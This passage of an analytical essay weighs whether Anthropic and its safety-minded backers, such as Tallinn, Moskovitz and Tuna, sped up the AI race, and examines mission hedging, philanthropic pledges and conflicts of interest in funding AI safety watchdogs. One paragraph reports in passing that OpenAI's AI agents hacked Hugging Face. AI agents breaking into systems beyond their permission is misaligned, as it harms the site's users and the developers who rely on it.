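Other labs soon adopted similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish policies of this kind. Anthropic calls this sort of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety.

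Amodei has also explained how he thinks Anthropic influences other companies. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The account is plausible, but Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

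Anthropic can't take all the credit for the scaling policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had been developing the idea when it was still called ARC Evals. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Most of the labs would probably have written some kind of policy without Anthropic, though its involvement probably led to earlier and more detailed ones. It is much less certain whether the policies slowed anyone's model training, and Anthropic never publicly said that its pledge had stopped a training run.

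Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Memorandum describes the replacement as a "dual condition", under which the company would pause only if it both led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe. Independent evaluators noted that this condition was much harder to trigger.

There is some logic to the change. A lab that pauses while it trails its rivals does not directly delay the frontier, and it may lose the money and staff it needs for safety work. But the old pledge was valuable mainly because it did not depend on what rivals did. Under the new rule, Anthropic is committed to pausing only if it judges that it is ahead, and in a close race it can reasonably say that it isn't sure. The change also gives competitors an excuse to weaken their own policies, though OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system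 without comparable protections.

### At the frontier from 2024

Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should not race ahead of other labs. Critics say the company changed course with Claude 3, which it released in March 2024 with test scores slightly above GPT-4's. After the release, people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether Anthropic's leaders had made a firm commitment not to push the frontier, as some remembered, or had only described the company's intentions at the time.

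The public record fits the weaker version better. In "Core Views", Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and would be thoughtful about demonstrating them, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. Those who recall a promise rely mostly on private conversations. A dated email or investor presentation containing the commitment would settle whether Anthropic broke its word. A broken promise would show that the company had changed its plans, but not that it sped up the race, since a rival might have released an equally good model that spring.

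The lead has since changed hands several times:

| Date | Measure | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Business use of AI models | OpenAI, with 50% |
| March 2024 | Test scores published with Claude 3 | Anthropic, slightly, over a year-old GPT-4 |
| 2025 | Business use of AI models | Anthropic with 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 | Google |
| February to June 2026 | Amodei's estimate for Mythos | Anthropic, by several months |
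| July to September 2026 | Mowshowitz's view of practical quality | OpenAI, for much of the period |
| October 2026 | Mowshowitz's view after Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |

The figures for business use come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) and match a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. They measure what customers chose, which also depends on price and sales effort. The last three rows are opinions, one of them from the company's own chief executive, but they agree with the view in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* that none of the three big American labs has kept the lead for long.

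Google and OpenAI would almost certainly be in a fierce race even without Anthropic. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reports that OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to improve ChatGPT faster.

Anthropic's own contribution to the race is easiest to see in programming. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's share of the market for AI coding tools at 42% in 2025, which gave OpenAI and Google a strong reason to improve theirs. Programming ability matters more to the race than most skills because AI companies can use it to build their next models. But GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, was on sale by 2022, so rivals already knew that programmers would pay for such tools. Anthropic probably made good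 coding agents arrive months earlier, and years earlier only if its rivals would otherwise have kept neglecting them.

Anthropic has also raised the demand for chips. TechCentral.ie reports that since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and that total could nearly double if cancellable and planned contracts are included. In the short term, rivals cannot use the chips Anthropic rents, but over several years such large orders encourage suppliers to build more. OpenAI had committed even more, $1.4 trillion by late 2025, so much of the expansion would have happened anyway.

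### A business that depends on speed

Anthropic may not be able to choose its own pace, judging by its draft prospectus. The company told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports. If that pattern holds, a lab that stops releasing models for half a year puts most of its income at risk.

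Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes its models as producing a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performing its research, including safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that handing this work to AI systems is speeding it up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it hands over even more of the work.

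The danger is that models will improve faster than people can check them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard new models. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

Tallinn sees the same pressure throughout the industry. He told Steve Hsu on the Manifold podcast that in such a cutthroat race, there is explicit demand within the companies to use each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. Anthropic may therefore be doing what any lab in its position would do. That is a reasonable defence of its managers, but it weakens the case for having funded a special kind of lab. During a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety 6% of its computing power for AI research, and 12% of the part that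 AI systems were using to do research. A less careful lab might have given less, but the great majority still went to other work.

### Mythos and the call to slow down

Anthropic's biggest public sacrifice was limiting the release of Mythos, an especially capable model, in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei said the company had held the model back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If no rival had anything as good, the public got a model of that quality up to four months later than it could have.

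However, holding back a release does not necessarily slow development, because the lab can keep using the model itself. Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos while customers waited for it. Rivals may have felt less pressure to release their own models, as Tallinn hoped, while Anthropic continued working on its next one. The episode is strong evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it will slow AI progress.

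In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek agreement with the rest of the world. In June, Scientific American had reported Anthropic's call for labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

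OpenAI matched the promise about evaluators. This is the best recent example of a race to the top, but OpenAI might have acted without Amodei's essay, because Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic there in recent weeks. Mowshowitz adds that neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* says the company was trying to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models, so the release did not contradict the essay, but it illustrates why he wanted other labs to join. The prospectus a month later also said that a slowdown would have to cover the whole industry.

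In November Anthropic did act alone. On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and protect the model from theft. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. That wait, though short, addresses the weakness in the Mythos decision. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

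Six weeks can look large or small. In a race where the next lab is three months behind, it uses up nearly half the lead. Compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, it is tiny:

6 weeks ÷ 52 weeks = about 12%

6 weeks ÷ 104 weeks = about 6%

The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone the work. Whether this slowed frontier AI development depends on what OpenAI and Google did in the same six weeks.

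Over five years, Anthropic has probably sped up AI progress overall, more likely by months than by years. Since 2024 it has been another strong competitor to two larger companies in every release cycle, while its known delays add up to a few months, and some of them slowed only releases. This judgement deserves moderate confidence at best. It would be wrong if Anthropic's example had led rivals to postpone important training runs, or if its founders would otherwise have helped OpenAI or Google advance even faster. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could have set the same example from second place, keeping much of the benefit while putting less pressure on everyone else.

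### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

The same question applies to the earlier labs, where the strongest claim is that each one provoked the next. Fear of DeepMind under Google seems to have led to OpenAI. In May 2015, months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Because Altman wrote this before either man had anything to justify, the email is better evidence than Musk's later recollections.

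It names Google, though, which would have been a leader in AI even without DeepMind. Google had started its Brain research group in 2011, and in 2013 it bought Geoffrey Hinton's small company, whose team, including Sutskever, had made the breakthrough in image recognition. That might have alarmed Musk and Altman enough to start OpenAI. DeepMind made a rival more likely, but it's impossible to say with confidence that OpenAI's founding depended on it.

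The role of safety-minded money in DeepMind's history is smaller still. Its essential first backer was Peter Thiel, who worried that advanced AI would arrive too late. Tallinn and Musk bought in later and ended up with about 4% between them. Even generous odds for each link leave their money with little responsibility for the whole chain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that DeepMind would have failed without them, a 60% chance that there would have been no OpenAI without DeepMind, and an 80% chance that there would have been no Anthropic without OpenAI:

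10% × 60% × 80% = about 5%

These numbers are guesses, but the small first one matters most. The link from OpenAI to Anthropic is the strongest of the three, because all seven founders worked at OpenAI and left because they disagreed with how its leaders ran it.

The strongest case that safety-minded money sped up the race is OpenAI. Musk's $38 million and Open Philanthropy's $30 million made up about half of the donations to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. That money helped assemble the team that built GPT-3, and ChatGPT then did more than any other product to start the public race. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, but the company was in no hurry to sell a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers declared a "code red". OpenAI very likely brought the race forward, perhaps by a year or more.

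It is less certain whether the donors caused the race to speed up. Reid Hoffman replaced Musk's money when it stopped, and Microsoft paid for most of the computing power behind ChatGPT. But Microsoft invested in an existing team, which donations had kept together for its first three years.

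## Giving the profits away, and the conflicts of interest

Backers who had little influence over a lab, and whose money may have sped up the race, can still argue that their profits could fund safety work. If AI advances quickly, their shares become very valuable, and they can spend the profits on making it safer. If AI stalls, the shares do badly, but there is also less need for safety spending.

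### Mission hedging

Donors call this strategy mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed it for foundation endowments, and Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (2018) extended it to other donors, including those worried about AI. In his main example, a climate foundation invests $1 million in oil companies. It earns $35,000 on average, compared with $50,000 from a diversified portfolio, but does about 11% more good because most of the money arrives when warming is severe, and he assumes that each dollar then achieves ten times as much.

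For AI, suppose a donor has $10 million to invest and plans to spend the proceeds on safety. Fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each $1 million does three times as much good if progress is fast:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each $1 million | 1 point | 3 points | |
| Value of a diversified fund | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
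| Value of a stake in a lab | $4 million | $32 million | $18 million |
| Good done with the fund | 20 points | 60 points | 40 points |
| Good done with the stake | 4 points | 96 points | 50 points |

The stake makes less money on average but does a quarter more good.

Rauno Miljand, who helps run Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, made a similar argument to The Wall Street Journal. According to ERR, he said it would be good news if Anthropic's value fell to zero, because that would probably mean nobody had built superintelligence and humanity had gained a few more years, and he considered both outcomes a win.

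### How the hedge can fail

Anthropic could also become worthless because OpenAI or Google beat it. AI would then be advancing fast, and a donor who had relied on Anthropic shares would have little money when it was most needed. Hillebrandt recommends spreading the hedge across several companies. Tallinn has done this to some extent, since Metaplanet also owns part of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

The hedge also assumes that buying the shares does not help the company. Hillebrandt warns that the strategy backfires when a start-up would not otherwise have found the money, and Anthropic's first round was probably close to that case. A donor who bought Google or Nvidia shares in 2021 would have had a hedge against fast AI progress without adding to any lab's budget, though the return would have been much smaller. Tallinn's profits therefore have to make up for whatever harm his original investment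 did.

Other donors may also become richer at the same time. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, each additional dollar may achieve less. Suppose the other gifts reduce the good done by each $1 million in the fast case from 3 points to 1.5:

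diversified fund: (20 × 1 + 20 × 1.5) ÷ 2 = 25 points

stake in a lab: (4 × 1 + 32 × 1.5) ÷ 2 = 26 points

The stake's advantage almost disappears. If AI shares crash while the danger remains, the same donors will all become poorer together.

Above all, the money may come too late. Hillebrandt makes this point about climate change, where oil shares could keep rising after it is too late to prevent the damage. Similarly, a lab's shares might be worth most shortly before it builds a system that nobody can control. Training researchers and passing laws take years, so a huge donation at that stage might achieve very little.

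In the example, a donor with a diversified fund can sell whenever a good project appears, but one with shares in a private lab may have to wait. The wait cancels the stake's advantage if it reduces the good done by each $1 million in the fast case to:

(4 × 1 + 32 × value) ÷ 2 = 40, so value = about 2.4 points

The stake is therefore the worse choice if delay reduces the money's usefulness by just over a fifth. Anthropic's first investors have already waited more than five years. A backer with other wealth can reduce the problem by giving that wealth away first and relying on the shares to replace it. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were both rich enough to do this, and both gave large sums to AI safety before they could freely sell their Anthropic shares. The problem of delay is greater for Anthropic employees whose wealth is mostly in company stock.

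### What Tallinn has gained and given

Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million and owned about 1.15% of Anthropic, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At the offer price of $83 a share, the stake was worth $15.6 billion, or 260 times his investment. It rose to about $18 billion by the close of the first day, and would be worth about $10 billion if Anthropic's market value were $1 trillion. A lock-up prevents him from selling for several months.

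These figures are uncertain. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) notes that estimates of Tallinn's undisclosed holding differ by billions of euros. The newspaper put his entire fortune at about €15.5 billion on the day of the listing, up from its estimate of €474 million two years earlier.

ERR reports that Tallinn's published list shows about $170 million in gifts to AI safety. That is nearly three times what he reportedly invested in Anthropic, but about 1% of what his stake was worth at the offer price. CzechCrunch gives a lower total, about $150 million, even though that figure also includes work on biological threats and other existential risks.

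Tallinn's grants grew from $22 million in 2021, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, to $51 million in 2024. Under a five-year pledge that began in 2020, he had to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. He exceeded the minimum in both years, when it was $14.4 million and $42 million.

The pledge has ended. He promised at least $10 million for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money. That round awarded about $34 million, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

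If Tallinn gave away 5% of a $15.6 billion stake each year, he would donate $780 million a year, about 15 times his 2024 grants. ERR News reported that he believes he can do the most good by investing in AI companies and using the returns to support safety nonprofits. But shortly after the listing, CzechCrunch reported that he had not announced what he would do with the new billions. His past gifts make it likely that he will give much of the money away. A public commitment with amounts and dates would let outsiders check whether he does so soon enough to matter.

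Safety groups could probably use some of the money immediately. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* described the competition for the fund's grants as "ridiculously contested", which suggests that good applicants were going unfunded. It is less clear that the groups could use 15 times as much, because they would need to hire experienced researchers and managers, many of whom already work at the labs.

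### Moskovitz, Tuna and Macroscopic Ventures

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have done more than Tallinn to commit their Anthropic gains to charity. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 to put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The article estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. If that estimate used Anthropic's $183 billion valuation from two months earlier, the shares would have been worth about $4 billion at the offer price, less some dilution.

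The couple had given away more than $4 billion across all causes by late 2025, the largest part to global health. They still had about $11 billion in personal wealth and another $10 billion in their foundation, so they never had to wait for Anthropic's listing to make safety grants. Their spokesperson has not named the nonprofit that holds the shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Outsiders therefore cannot see when it sells or which groups receive the money.

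Even less is public about Macroscopic Ventures, the former Center for Emerging Risk Research. There is no reliable figure for how much it invested in Anthropic, and it is not known whether it has sold. The share prices do show what even a small investment could have become. Allowing for the ten-for-one split in 2026, each $1 million would have grown to:

Series A: $1 million ÷ $2.57 × 10 × $83 = about $323 million

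Series B: $1 million ÷ $11.2261 × 10 × $83 = about $74 million

If the Center put a few million dollars into the first round and kept the shares, its successor could afford to be one of the largest funders of AI safety. It could also spend the profits on its other aims, such as AI welfare.

### The founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have promised much more than any of its early backers. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which KSL values at $112 billion. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, relaying Fortune, gives about $150 billion. The founders own about 1.69 billion shares, and the two reports seem to use different prices:

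1.69 billion × 80% × $83 = about $112 billion

1.69 billion × 80% × $111.50 = about $151 billion

The lower figure uses the offer price, and the higher one matches the opening price. Charities cannot count on either sum, because Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not named recipients or dates.

The founders could give away most of their shares and keep control of the company. Each can remain a member of Founder LLC, which holds the special voting share, by keeping 2% of the ordinary Class A shares he or she owned at the listing. This makes the pledges easier to keep, but it also means that donating most of their wealth would not reduce the founders' say over how fast Anthropic develops AI.

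Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion offer valuation, to a public benefit fund. The company owns the fund through a limited liability company, so the fund, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum each year. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Anthropic could even take the money back. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's work and will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

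Anthropic expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public purposes through the founders' pledges, the fund, and employees' donations, which the company matches, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The pledges and the fund account for about 12.5%. The rest depends largely on how much employees give, and many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

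No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since employees can support anything from mosquito nets to political campaigns. The early backers have given much less than the founders have promised, but groups have already spent much of that money on research and advocacy. Work done in 2021 could influence today's models, while a pledge with no date may fund nothing until much more dangerous models exist.

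### Owners who fund the watchdogs

An investor can own part of a lab and also fund the groups that are supposed to judge it. If Anthropic's share price rises, the investor has more to give away, and a report that damages the company can leave them with less. Donating the shares to a nonprofit removes the personal profit but not this incentive, because the nonprofit's budget still depends on the share price.

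Open Philanthropy's policy defined a conflict of interest as a conflict between someone's private interests and their official responsibilities. This definition clearly covers a grant officer married to a lab executive, but it is less clear whether it covers a charity whose own wealth depends on the lab.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, shows how such a conflict can arise. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, granted it $36 million in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group to analyse how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood was therefore investigating Anthropic's main competitor while depending on Anthropic shareholders for much of its money. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, so it evidently trusted the group to be fair, but it had few qualified alternatives. Coefficient's chief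 executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

Personal ties add to the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, led the work on the company's revised scaling policy of February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Under that policy, outside reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims may not have a financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky said Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares could therefore satisfy the rule while getting much of its income from people who own them.

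### Muted criticism

Donations can make criticism of a lab milder even if no donor asks anyone to stay silent. A charity director who hopes for a grant may soften a report. Donors may also prefer groups they agree with, so that critics who want to shut the labs down stay small while friendlier organisations grow. Rules against interference would help with the director's self-censorship but would not change which groups donors prefer.

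Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her complaint fits the theory, but Coefficient could also have refused because it thought the campaign would fail. Stronger evidence would be a change in Coefficient's behaviour after Moskovitz and Tuna bought their shares in 2021, such as rejecting critics similar to those it had funded before. Internal notes on the rejected applications would be better still.

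Some evidence also counts against the charge. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause that Anthropic rejected. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, his 2025 grant round gave about $2 million to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how quickly AI could become dangerous. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this and still printed Elmore's accusation. These examples show that shareholders sometimes fund unwelcome opinions, but they don't show how many critics never received money or decided not to apply.

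Funders mostly rely on disclosure and recusal, in which a person with a conflict stays out of the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the people who recommend grants declare their conflicts and vote on them before discussing the applicants. These rules cover the recommenders' conflicts but not Tallinn's, because he cannot recuse himself from giving away his own money.

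Grantees can protect their impartiality by refusing donations. METR, the model-testing nonprofit, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down gifts to protect both its impartiality and its reputation for it. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on gifts from frontier lab employees.

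The conflict will probably grow as Anthropic's staff start to donate. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the main channels for their giving, which would give it reason to avoid offending future donors as well as current ones. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient has acknowledged that it supplies too large a share of AI safety funding and has urged others to correct its blind spots. Funders with no AI shares would be particularly useful here because they could support the groups that Anthropic's shareholders like least.

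### Rules that favour one lab

Some critics in the technology industry also accuse people connected to Anthropic of using fears about safety to get rules that hurt its competitors. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI progress and shut out the competition.

Safety rules can favor large labs over start-ups even when nobody intends it. Suppose a rule requires testing that costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a lab that brings in $50 billion, but half of it for a start-up that brings in $100 million. An investor in the larger lab could sincerely support the rule and also profit from it.

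Transformer reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and that its employees had given another $401,250 to the campaigns of four such politicians. Coefficient also pays for policy advocacy. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, which she thinks the United States regulated almost out of existence after accidents that better early rules could have prevented. On that view, regulation benefits the industry in the long run. Critics may see this argument as an admission of self-interest, while defenders may see it as common sense.

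This spending shows that Anthropic and its backers want regulation, but not that they want it to favour the company. A better test is how much a proposed rule would burden Anthropic. Amodei has called for limits on chip exports to China, which would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. That fits the charge, although the limits also have a safety rationale. He has also opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, which would have spared both Anthropic and its rivals new rules. To prove the charge against the funders, critics would need to find a rule that the funders supported because it exempted Anthropic, or stopped supporting because it did not.

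The charge is weakest against Tallinn, because he favours a cap on computing power that could sharply reduce the value of his shares. If the cap cut the share price to half the offer price, his estimated stake would lose nearly $8 billion in value.
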